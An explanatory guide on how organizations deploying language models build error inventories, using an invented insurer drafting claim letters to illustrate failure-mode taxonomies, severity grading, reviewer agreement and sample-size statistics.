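# How deploying organizations can map a model's failure modes on their own tasks

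## What an error inventory is and why a deployer needs its own

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text such as answers, summaries, letters and computer code. Most organizations that use these models did not train them. A hospital, bank or government agency usually rents a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or downloads one, and uses it for its own tasks. The model will make mistakes on those tasks, and someone in the organization needs to know which mistakes it makes, how often they occur and how much harm they do.

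Such an organization is usually called a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which gives the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, applies the word to any person, agency or other body that uses an AI system under its own authority. For mapping errors, the relevant deployers are the narrower group of organizations that use a model in their own work without having trained it. They usually have no access to the training data, so they have to learn the model's faults from its output.

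An error inventory is a deployer's list of the model's failure modes on the deployer's own task. A failure mode is a recurring kind of mistake, described narrowly enough that two reviewers would recognize it. "Gives the date of the claim as the date of the accident" is narrow enough, but "inaccurate" is not, because two people could apply it to quite different outputs. The inventory lists each failure mode with its frequency, its severity and some examples. It includes both frequency and severity because risk depends on both, and the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

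An error inventory is easily confused with an error taxonomy or an error profile. An error taxonomy is the set of categories reviewers use to sort errors, defined before any errors are counted. An error profile is the distribution of a model's errors by kind, severity and type of case, as opposed to its overall score.

### An invented insurer

As an invented example, suppose an insurer uses an assistant to draft 20,000 claim letters a month. Reviewers pick 300 of them at random, check them against the claim files, and find errors in 27.

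| What the reviewers found | Letters | Share of the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a policy exclusion | 12 | 4.0% |
| Gives a wrong date or amount | 7 | 2.3% |
| Cites the wrong policy | 3 | 1.0% |
| Promises a payment nobody approved | 2 | 0.7% |
| Other kinds of error, each seen once | 3 | 1.0% |
| Any error | 27 | 9.0% |

Scaled up to a month's work, 9% is about 1,800 faulty letters, though a sample of 300 gives only a rough idea of the true number. The table is a tally and still falls short of an inventory, because it leaves out how bad each error is and where one kind ends and the next begins. A full entry for the first row might look like this:

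| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Omitted exclusion |
| Definition | The policy has an exclusion that bears on this claim, and the letter does not mention it |
| Does not count | The letter states the exclusion in other words, or the exclusion is irrelevant to the claim |
| Frequency | 12 of 300 letters, random sample |
| Severity | High: the customer may pay for repairs that the insurer will not cover |
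| Example | The claim describes a slow leak, which the policy excludes; the letter invites the customer to send in repair bills |
| Suspected cause | The search step may be missing the page of exclusions; unconfirmed |
| Version | Model, instructions, document collection and date of the sample |

The last field matters because the count holds only for the setup that produced the letters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports record the system version, the environment, the task and the criteria for success, along with the assumptions that connect the test to the risk.

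Ranking errors by severity can reorder the whole list. Two promises of unapproved payments might cost the insurer more than seven wrong dates. In medicine, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%) of models working through clinical cases. Of the 93 separate errors, 27 were graded low severity, 56 medium and 10 high, and none had the potential to harm a patient directly. A reader could not infer that split from the error rate alone.

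### Leaving out and getting wrong

The omitted exclusion is an error of omission, because the letter lacks something it needed. The wrong date is an error of commission, which means the letter states or does something wrong. The distinction matters because reviewers catch the two in different ways. A reviewer who checks each sentence of a letter against the file will find the wrong date but can miss the omitted exclusion, since every sentence in the letter may be true without it. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to know what the letter should have contained or read the policy first.

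Omissions can be far more common than wrong statements. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) compares 30 models on cancer cases, using a checklist made for each patient. In the work-up phase, when doctors establish what the patient has, the models left out 33.4% of the necessary decisions and got 0.3% wrong. Omissions outnumbered errors in 29 of the 30 models. The exact figures depend on the checklists, since a more demanding one produces more omissions from the same answers, but that alone probably doesn't explain a hundredfold gap.

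The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyze about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 sets of test tasks, and sorted them into 17 categories. "Missing required element" was the second most common category, after faulty logic. The researchers examined such answers themselves and found that in most of them the model had answered only part of the question or ignored one of its conditions. They also found that earlier research had hardly discussed this kind of error. Automatic checking alone is not enough to catch omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that a language model checking clinical notes was much better at spotting wrong statements than omissions.

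### Why the whole application is the thing to test

The insurer's customers get the output of an application, which is the model together with its instructions, the documents it receives, its tools and the surrounding software. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists the usual parts. An input filter screens the request. A system prompt gives the model its standing instructions. A search step fetches passages from the organization's own documents, the model writes a response from those passages, and an output filter screens the result.

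Any of these can cause a bad letter. If the search step fetches last year's policy, the model will accurately describe that policy. The instructions may tell the model to keep letters short, and the exclusions are the first thing it cuts. Software may paste the wrong amount into a correct draft. A letter may also break a local rule that no model could know from its training, such as which payments need a manager's signature.

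In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a common type of question-answering application, which searches a document collection and then has a model write the answer. Their application split documents into passages, searched them, ranked the results and passed the best to the model. The researchers confirmed 377 wrong answers by hand and marked the earliest step at which each had gone wrong. In 284 of them, or three quarters, that step came before the model wrote anything. For example, one question asked which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The search found the passage with the first defendant's eight-year sentence, but the ranking step placed it too low to pass on. The model saw only the second defendant's four-year sentence and named it as the longer.

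Leung and colleagues then changed how the application cut up documents and how many passages it passed on, but left the writing step alone. Wrong answers on the same questions fell from 832 to 534. The mix of errors also depended on the documents. A second collection, which people had already divided into self-contained paragraphs, produced no errors from bad cutting. They had not tuned their application much before counting errors, so a well-engineered one might show a smaller share of errors from the early steps. Even so, a deployer that tested only the model would have missed most of the errors in this application and could not have seen the improvement.

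Correct answers can also come from a faulty process. IMDA gives the example of an application that answers correctly even though its search step retrieved irrelevant documents. The model was able to answer without the right documents, but it may not be able to do so on the next question.

How much harm a mistake does also depends on the deployment. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* contrasts a healthcare application, where there may be very little tolerance for invented facts, with a helpdesk for an organization's own staff. In the Singapore pilot it describes, which paired deployers with outside testers, a hospital was concerned about wrong facts in summaries of patients' reports, and a bank was concerned about emails that break the rules on investment advice. A wrong date in the insurer's internal notes is a nuisance, but the same error in a letter telling a customer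 how long they have to appeal could make them lose the chance to appeal. So a deployer can start from another organization's list of failure modes, but the frequencies and severities will not carry over.

### Finding failures and counting them

Building an inventory involves discovering which failures exist and estimating how often they occur, two jobs that need different evidence.

To discover errors, the insurer should test cases where they are likely, such as customers with two policies, claims that straddle a renewal date, and policies that lapsed last week. Suppose an experienced claims handler writes 50 awkward claims like these and the assistant fails on 20. Those failures are useful for discovery, but they don't mean that the assistant fails on 40% of claims, because the handler chose these for their awkwardness and nobody knows how often similar claims occur among the 20,000.

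To estimate how often errors occur, the insurer draws letters at random from the month's ordinary work, and reviewers apply fixed definitions to all of them. The error rate in the sample then estimates the rate across all the month's letters, within a margin of error. But a random sample consists mostly of routine cases, so it will often miss a rare and expensive failure. The three kinds of error that appeared only once each in the insurer's sample suggest there are more kinds the reviewers haven't seen.

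IMDA similarly distinguishes ready-made tests from red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make an application fail. Ready-made tests suit failures that people already anticipate, while red-teaming can reveal blind spots. The two jobs support each other. Once the claims handler has found a new failure and defined it, reviewers can start counting it in random samples. Until they have done so, the accurate entry under "frequency" is "not yet estimated".

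### What a benchmark score could predict

All this takes work, so a deployer may reasonably ask whether it could use published benchmark results instead. A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. IMDA likens it to an exam with an answer sheet. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history.

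Suppose model A scores 90% on some benchmark and model B scores 85%. There are three different things the insurer might hope to learn from this:

- whether A will also write better claim letters than B
- how many of A's letters will contain an error
- which errors those will be

The insurer needs the first answer to choose a model, the second to decide how many reviewers to employ, and the third to tell the reviewers what to look for. A benchmark could be good for one of these decisions and useless for another. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that in image recognition the ranking of models carried over well from one set of pictures to the next, but their accuracies did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance, and a deployer can ask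 which of the three predictions failed.

The third prediction requires the most from a score, as simple arithmetic shows. If two models each get 900 of 1,000 tasks right, their scores are identical and each has made 100 errors. Those errors may fall on the same 100 tasks, or the models may have no failed task in common. If the errors were independent, meaning that one model's failure on a task didn't change the other's chance of failing, the models would both fail on about 10 tasks (10% of 10% of 1,000).

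Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of tasks that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 0.1, the probability that both fail on the same task is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In 1,000 tasks, they would share 100 errors if the correlation were 1, 10 if it were 0, and none if it were about −0.11.

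Real models fall in between. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 between pairs of 15 models on two groups of benchmark questions. With these correlations, the formula gives roughly 52 and 44 shared errors, though this is only an illustration because not all of Chen's models were right 90% of the time. Both figures are far higher than chance would produce, but about half of each model's errors are still on tasks that the other gets right.

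This kind of overlap counts the tasks that both models fail, but an error profile also covers how they fail. Two models can fail on the same claim in different ways, one by leaving out the exclusion and the other by misquoting it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one multiple-choice leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. So the kinds of error also partly overlap.

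A single score can conceal which kinds of errors a model makes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, had several language models label tweets as civil or uncivil. The model with the best overall result mislabeled 16% of the civil tweets and 47% of the uncivil ones. The fourth-best model did meaningfully better on uncivil tweets and worse on civil ones. An organization that wanted to catch abuse might well prefer the fourth-best model, but it would have chosen the top one if it had relied on the overall ranking.

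The insurer could face the same choice if a second model also makes errors in 27 of 300 letters, but mostly gets dates and amounts wrong. Ordinary software can check these against the claim file and stop many of the faulty letters before they go out, whereas finding an omitted exclusion requires a person who has read the policy.

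## Reading sampled outputs and sorting the errors into types

The insurer's reviewers could count 12 omitted exclusions in 300 letters only because someone had already defined omitted exclusions as a type of error and written down what counted as one. People usually develop such categories by reading sampled outputs. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) describe a procedure for this that they teach to engineers and product managers. They adapted it from qualitative research, where people sort interviews and field notes into themes.

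### From a note to a category

The reading starts with traces, which are full records of single runs of the application. The trace for a claim letter contains the claim, the policy pages that the search step fetched, the model's draft and anything the filters changed. Someone who knows the work reads each trace and writes a free-form note about what went wrong, which is called open coding. The reader then groups similar notes into categories, which is called axial coding, relabels the earlier traces with those categories and counts how often each one occurs. Reading stops at saturation, when new traces no longer add or change a category.

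The pair's longer guide, *AI Evals*, explains that reviewers should start without a list of errors because those with a checklist concentrate on its items and can overlook everything else. It also recommends noting faults unrelated to the model, such as a missing feature. In a long trace, the reviewer should begin with the first thing that went wrong, because one early fault often causes several later ones.

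In one of the insurer's cases, a customer reports that a pipe under her sink leaked for months and rotted the floor. The assistant drafts a friendly letter confirming that the policy covers water damage and asking for the repair bills. A claims handler opens the trace and writes: "No exclusions page among the fetched pages. Policy excludes slow leaks. Letter asks for bills anyway." The handler doesn't try to work out why the search step missed the page. Husain and Shankar advise leaving causes until later because they find that people then write better notes and get through more traces.

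After 30 letters the handler has a pile of notes, and four of them look alike.

| Handler's note | First grouping | After rereading |
|---|---|---|
| Policy excludes slow leaks; letter asks for repair bills | Missing policy terms | Omitted exclusion |
| Policy excludes theft from unlocked sheds; letter never mentions it | Missing policy terms | Omitted exclusion |
| Customer pays the first $500; letter leaves this out | Missing policy terms | Omitted deductible |
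| Letter mentions the fence exclusion, but only in its last line | Missing policy terms | No error |

"Missing policy terms" is too broad, because it covers two omissions that need different repairs. The deductible is a number in the claim system, so ordinary software could insert it into every letter, but no field in that system shows which exclusion bears on a claim. The handler also has to decide whether an exclusion in the last line, as in the fence letter, counts as omitted. The handler decides that it doesn't, adds this to the definition, then rereads the letters that had seemed fine and finds two more omitted exclusions. Without this relabeling, the count would depend on how early in the pile the handler first noticed the problem.

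### Two taxonomies built by reading

Researchers at Stanford used a similar method, but had a model do much of the reading. Stanford Health Care uses a language model to draft replies to messages patients send through its online portal, and clinicians then edit or discard the drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) set out to build a taxonomy of the errors in those drafts.

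Physicians and researchers first wrote a seed taxonomy of 37 error codes from experience. OpenAI's o3-mini then went through 1,000 patient messages, each with the AI draft and the clinician's final reply. It labeled errors with the existing codes and proposed a new code when none fitted, which happened 13 times. A physician reviewed the old and new codes together, resolved duplicates, reorganized the groups and added codes where the existing ones were too broad. As part of this review, the physician coded another 100 example messages by hand. The final taxonomy has 59 codes in five domains. At least nine of them came from the physician's review, since the seed list and the model's proposals total only 50.

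The team then built an automated checker, a model that flagged drafts containing errors and assigned the error codes. A plain version received the patient's message, the draft and details from the medical record. A second version also received up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies. A physician labeled 100 of the same drafts so that the researchers could compare the checkers' labels with the physician's.

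| 100 drafts | Plain checker | Checker with past replies | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with at least one error | 43 | 36 | 57 |
| Drafts given exactly the physician's codes | 33 | 50 | |
| Physician's 102 error labels that it found | 30 | 59 | |
| Error labels that the physician did not give | 102 | 75 | |
| F1 score | 0.256 | 0.500 | |

The F1 score combines the share of real errors that a checker finds with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Past replies helped a great deal, but the better checker still missed 43 of the physician's 102 labels, and more than half of its flags didn't match the physician's. Its most notable misses were breaches of local workflow rules. Chen and colleagues note that staff sometimes don't write these rules down, so a model has nowhere to learn them. The checkers also flagged many plain instructions as ambiguous.

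The physician judged 57 of 100 drafts faulty, but that is not a reliable estimate of the error rate at Stanford, because the researchers chose equal numbers of drafts with and without automated flags. Only one physician provided the reference labels, so nobody knows how closely a second physician would have agreed.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering Systems*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had two scientists read and comment on each answer from an application that searched scientific papers and used a small open model to answer questions about them. The scientists asked 68 questions about papers they had written themselves, so they knew what a good answer would contain.

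The scientists and the model's developer then turned the comments into short codes. They produced 49 different ones, of which 20 came from both sides, 14 only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists. For one answer about tests of a microphone array, the developer noted missing detail, while the scientist also noted a problem with the chronology. In three two-hour meetings the team grouped the codes into seven categories:

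- incorrect answers
- hallucinations, meaning invented content that looks plausible
- incomplete answers
- misread questions
- poor synthesis across papers
- formatting problems
- system failures

Two of the team's decisions would help a deployer build its own taxonomy. The team dropped "misleading" as a code because almost any error can mislead, so the word describes a consequence, not a kind of error. They also coded incorrect and incomplete answers separately because a wrong number needs checking against the source, while a missing one needs better extraction. An answer with both faults received both codes.

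Ten other scientists then tried the application on their own papers, with 12 questions each. They first commented freely, and the researchers coded those comments without using the existing list. All seven categories appeared again. The scientists then reviewed the answers using a 34-question inventory based on the schema. Only one of the ten had noticed made-up citation details, such as wrong authors or page numbers, in the free comments, but eight found them with the inventory.

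Some of that gain may come from looking twice, because the study had no group that reread the answers without the inventory. But the scientists had checked numbers and methods closely from the start, and most had never thought to check the citations. In their free comments, they also reported three kinds of hallucination that the inventory didn't cover, including invented equations. So a deployer probably wants its reviewers to read freely first and then use a list, though one shorter than the inventory's 34 questions, which the scientists found tiring.

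### How well the advice holds up

Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend reading at least 30 traces without software suggestions and at least 100 in all, and continuing for as long as the reader is still learning something. These numbers come from practice, not an experiment, and they suit broad categories better than narrow ones. The scientists drew their seven categories from 68 answers, and the categories still held after 120 more, but narrower kinds of error kept appearing. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 messages and still had few or no examples of some rare but clinically important codes.

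A hundred traces can also contain too few errors to sort into types. At the insurer's error rate of 9%, a hundred random letters would include about nine faulty ones. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of how models handle text in images, used a much stricter stopping rule. It sampled 1,000 errors and treated the list as saturated when 50 in a row had added no new code. The insurer would have to read about 550 random letters to see 50 faulty ones.

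Husain and Shankar partly avoid this problem by choosing varied traces and, after the first 30, having software look for more cases like the failures found so far. This helps reviewers find more errors per hour of reading. But the resulting counts can't go into the inventory as frequencies, and neither can the count of failures on the claims handler's 50 awkward claims.

Husain and Shankar advise appointing one expert in the subject, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", to make the decisions. For the insurer this might be a senior claims handler. One person can settle disputes quickly and apply a single standard, and Husain and Shankar consider this enough for most small and medium-sized companies. But one person reading alone could miss problems. Of the 49 codes, 14 would have been lost if only the scientists had read the answers, and 15 if only the developer had. Some of those codes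 were probably different words for the same thing, but the developer did look at how the model extracted information from text, which the scientists mostly ignored. Husain and Shankar also want engineers and product managers to read together at the start. So it seems best to have several people write notes and one person decide on the categories.

Software can now do much of the sorting. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, June 2026) describes a tool that revises the taxonomy while a person annotates. When a new pattern appears, the tool checks earlier records for it, so the person has less relabeling to do, a tedious step that is easy to skip. The tool also uses the labels so far to choose what the person should read next.

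The pair still insist on doing the first 30 traces by hand, because early suggestions can bias the reader. They offer no test of this claim, and in *Reading, Not Thinking* a model wrote the first codes and people reviewed every change. But the Stanford checker gives some support for starting by hand. A model that can't recognize breaches of unwritten local rules is unlikely to propose a category for them, and a reviewer who starts from the model's list may never add one. Grouping needs supervision too. *AI Evals* gives the example of a model that files "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under login issues, although the first is a stability problem and the second is a speed problem.

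### Borrowing a scheme

Some fields already have error taxonomies. Translators have Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which people use to assess both human and machine translation. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes its seven broad dimensions and the narrower error types beneath them. Accuracy, for instance, includes addition, omission and mistranslation. Hardly anyone uses the complete list. An organization picks the types it needs, gives each a weight and has reviewers mark every error with a type and a severity.

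A scheme like this saves months of arguing over definitions and lets organizations compare results. It also reminds reviewers to look for errors they might not think of, as the inventory did for the scientists. But it needs adapting even within translation. *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* (Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues, 2024) adapted a typology oriented toward European languages to describe errors in Asian ones more accurately. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had to add a type after a pilot run, for passages too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors. The insurer could use "omission" from MQM, but it would still have to read its letters to find out that they omit exclusions.

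Engineers use a different method, failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways a part or process could fail, often before anyone has built it, and rates each for severity, occurrence and detectability. The ratings usually run from 1 to 10, with a detectability of 10 for the failures that are hardest to detect. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number. If the insurer rated omitted exclusions 8 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 9 for detectability, the result would be 432. Wrong amounts, rated 6, 5 and 2, would get only 60, because software can check them against the claim file.

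An error inventory should include detectability, since an error that staff reliably catch does less harm than one they miss. At Stanford, the better checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians seem to have rejected many of the bad ones. A few subtle omissions, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. That difference amounts to only a draft or two out of the 132 used, but it is what one would expect if omissions are harder to notice.

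Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection ratings is less useful. A potentially ruinous error that is rare and easy to spot (10 × 2 × 2) gets the same 40 points as a trivial one that is more frequent and harder to spot (2 × 4 × 5). The ratings are also guesses until someone has read outputs. Before launch, a deployer can use the engineers' method to list the failures it fears. It can then replace the guessed occurrence ratings with measured frequencies and keep the three ratings separate.

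### Deciding how bad an error is

In MQM, severity reflects an error's effect on how usable the text is, according to W3C's *MQM Terminology*. An insurer would care more about what happens to the customer, and could write its scale in those terms:

| Level | Meaning for a claim letter |
|---|---|
| Minor | The customer may be puzzled but will do the right thing |
| Major | Somebody has to write again to put the matter right |
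| Critical | The customer could lose money or a legal right and be unable to recover it |

Three severity levels with stated consequences are easier to apply than marks out of ten. Husain and Shankar go further and recommend a pass or fail for each failure mode, because reviewers disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and tend to choose middle scores when they are unsure. A deployer can use pass or fail to record whether an error is present, then rate its severity only if it is.

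Errors of the same type can differ in severity. Transius, a translation research center at the University of Geneva, notes in its framework that a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage and insignificant elsewhere. Similarly, the insurer's wrong dates are minor in a greeting but critical in an appeal deadline. If reviewers grade the severity of each error, the inventory can show that, for example, one of the seven wrong dates was critical and the rest were minor.

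Many schemes turn severity into points, and the choice of points can decide which output looks worse. *LQM* (2026), based on MQM, assigns 1 point to a minor error, 5 to a major one and 25 to a critical one. *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, uses multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500. Suppose one letter has a single critical error, another has seven major ones, and every error type has the same weight. The second letter is worse under LQM, by 35 points to 25, but the first is worse with the Parliament's multipliers, by 1,500 to 1,050. Neither set of weights is wrong, but a deployer that reports only the total hides its judgment about harm from readers. Reporting the number of errors at each severity level avoids this.

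*Experts, Errors, and Context* leaves out the critical level because what counts as critical often depends on context, and the study covered translations of all kinds. A deployer knows its own context, so it has much less reason to drop the level that matters most to it.

### When two reviewers disagree

If a category is well defined, two people who label the same letters separately should mostly agree. The obvious measure is the percentage of letters on which they do, but this can flatter them when an error is rare. Suppose two reviewers check 100 letters for omitted exclusions:

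| | Reviewer B: omitted | Reviewer B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: omitted | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Reviewer A: fine | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 92 letters. But two people who each flagged ten letters at random would agree on most of them too. They would both flag a letter 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got beyond that:

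κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) sets out the usual guidelines, which call values between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate, those up to 0.8 substantial and those above 0.8 almost perfect. These bands are only conventions. The insurer can act on the counts instead. The reviewers agreed on six of the 14 letters that at least one of them flagged, which leaves eight to discuss.

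Reviewers should have shared definitions before anyone computes kappa. In *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), two people separately labeled 168 faults in document files without a common list of codes. One ended up with 22 labels and the other with 120. Even after the researchers merged synonyms, kappa was only 0.34, mainly because one person had named types of fault and the other had described almost every fault individually. For *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of 705 problems reported by users of open models, the researchers first labeled 50 together and discussed their differences until they agreed on how to apply the taxonomy. Their kappa then exceeded 0.92. The tasks differ, so the practice round can't explain the whole difference in kappa, but Husain and Shankar also recommend agreeing on definitions first. Reviewers label separately, find the wording that caused each disagreement,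 add a rule or an example to the definition and relabel the letters it affects. If they still disagree, the deciding expert chooses and records why.

Agreement in everyday work is often well below 0.92. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* reports that kappas between people are often 0.2 to 0.3, and that tired annotators can miss half the defects. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), agreement between people marking translation errors by category reached an F1 score of 0.36 at most. Lommel and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement comes from the ambiguity of language, so even trained linguists will disagree about single sentences, though they agree more on longer samples.

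That warning is fair for errors of tone or clarity, but it applies less to omitted exclusions, which can usually be checked against the policy. Severity may be harder to agree on than type. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 for a defect's category but 0.46 for its severity. However, these figures compare the original author with language models, and with only 18 defects the kappa for severity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8.

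Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong. Nine of the ten scientists didn't mention the made-up citation details until they had the inventory. If two of those nine had labeled the same answers, they would have agreed perfectly that the citations were fine.

### When the reviewers' standards move

A more awkward objection is that reviewers' criteria change as they read. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade the output of a model that picked out well-known people and organizations from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to accept outputs in which most names were. The researchers called this criteria drift. Because of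 it, a letter reviewed on Monday and another reviewed on Friday may receive different labels for the same fault, and the total then mixes two standards.

To avoid the problems of a single round of review, reviewers can revise the definitions during the first reading, then freeze them and label everything again. Later corrections can also be worthwhile. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), the researchers had a model label a large collection of texts. After studying its errors, they tightened the rules for human coders and corrected some of the human labels.

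But reviewers' criteria can also drift without the reviewers having learned anything. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who judged chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria without necessarily becoming more accurate, and some confused correctness with depth. The practitioners may have changed the proper-noun rule because they realized they had asked for too much, or because they got used to what the model produced. If an insurer's reviewers begin to accept letters that mention only the main exclusion, the insurer should want to know which of these has happened. Requiring a date, a reason and the deciding expert's approval for each change to a definition at least makes a gradual lowering of standards visible.

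Comparing months also requires a check on whether the reviewers' standards have changed, and relabeling all the old letters each time would take too much work. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected human ratings of research ideas in two waves and used a set of control ideas to separate changes in the raters' standards from changes in the ideas. The insurer could do this by slipping the same 20 old letters into every month's batch. If reviewers now fail four that they used to pass, some of this month's rise in errors probably comes from stricter reviewing.

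### When the model changes

Categories that fit one model's errors may not fit the next model's well. Some of the faults in the scientific question-answering study came from a small model that couldn't read figures, and a deployer with a newer model might never see them. The newer model could also fail in ways the old categories don't cover, and reviewers would force those errors into the nearest category or overlook them.

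Broad error categories seem to apply across many models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, for instance, sorted the errors of 83 models into 17 categories. One of these, "missing required element", would cover an omitted exclusion, but it would also cover a missing signature, so it gives a reviewer little idea of what to look for. Narrow categories can also stay useful when the model changes if they are defined by what the letter must contain. "Omits an exclusion" is one such category, because any model or human clerk can make that error. A category like "repeats the opening paragraph" describes one model's habit and may be empty after the next upgrade.

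Husain and Shankar recommend a new round of error analysis, with at least 100 fresh traces, whenever the model changes. It makes sense to write the first notes without the old list, for the same reason as in the first round. If the insurer is still choosing between models, it can build the taxonomy from all of their outputs together. *Reading, Not Thinking* did this with errors sampled evenly across models.

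The share of faulty letters in the inventory's "other" row then shows how well the categories fit the new model's errors. In the insurer's first sample, that row held three of the 27 faulty letters, or 11%. If it holds a third of the new model's faulty letters, the categories need revising. Reviewers should still check for the old failure modes, because an empty row for omitted exclusions is evidence of improvement only if they kept reading the policies.

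## How many outputs to read, and what a sample can miss

The insurer's reviewers read 300 of the month's 20,000 letters. Another random 300 would have produced somewhat different counts, so each frequency in the inventory needs a range around it. The width of that range depends on how many letters the reviewers read and hardly at all on how many the assistant wrote. If the insurer sent two million letters a month, a random 300 would give an almost equally precise estimate of the error rate.

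### The range around a rate

The reviewers found errors in 27 of 300 letters, or 9%. Statisticians usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of random samples. The textbook formula takes the observed rate p̂ and goes 1.96 standard errors either way:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 27 of 300 letters, this gives a range of 5.8% to 12.2%, which is reasonable. For the two unapproved promises, it gives −0.3% to 1.6%, and a rate can't be negative. For an error that nobody found, it gives 0% to 0%, but 300 letters can't prove that the error never happens.

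The formula rests on the central limit theorem, the CLT in the title of a paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, both of which performed well even in small samples. Wilson's method keeps every possible true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that possible rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, the interval is

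(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Common statistical software includes it. For the insurer's sample it gives these ranges:

| Error | Letters in 300 | 95% Wilson interval | Letters a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 27 | 6.3% to 12.8% | 1,250 to 2,560 |
| Omitted exclusion | 12 | 2.3% to 6.9% | 460 to 1,370 |
| Wrong date or amount | 7 | 1.1% to 4.7% | 230 to 950 |
| Wrong policy cited | 3 | 0.3% to 2.9% | 70 to 580 |
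| Unapproved promise | 2 | 0.18% to 2.4% | 37 to 480 |

The overall rate is precise enough to plan staffing, but the sample is compatible with both 37 and 480 unapproved promises a month. The insurer might ignore 37 and suspend the assistant over 480. The order of the rows is also uncertain. If omitted exclusions and wrong dates or amounts were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would still turn up about 36% of the time.

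Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many letters. If the rate stayed at 9%, a sample of 100 would give a range of 4.8% to 16.2%, and a sample of 1,200 would give 7.5% to 10.8%. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on the decision. After 300 letters, an insurer that won't tolerate an error rate above 5% can already conclude that the rate is too high, but one with a limit of 10% can't yet tell whether the rate is acceptable.

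These formulas treat every letter as an independent draw. Suppose the 300 letters came from 60 claims, five from each. If the search step missed the exclusions page for a claim, several of its letters probably have the same fault. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of letters per claim and ρ is the correlation between letters on the same claim. With a correlation of 0.3, the 300 letters would give about as much information as 136 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that a common correction for clustered data still produces unreliable intervals in small samples, so the simplest remedy is to draw one letter per claim.

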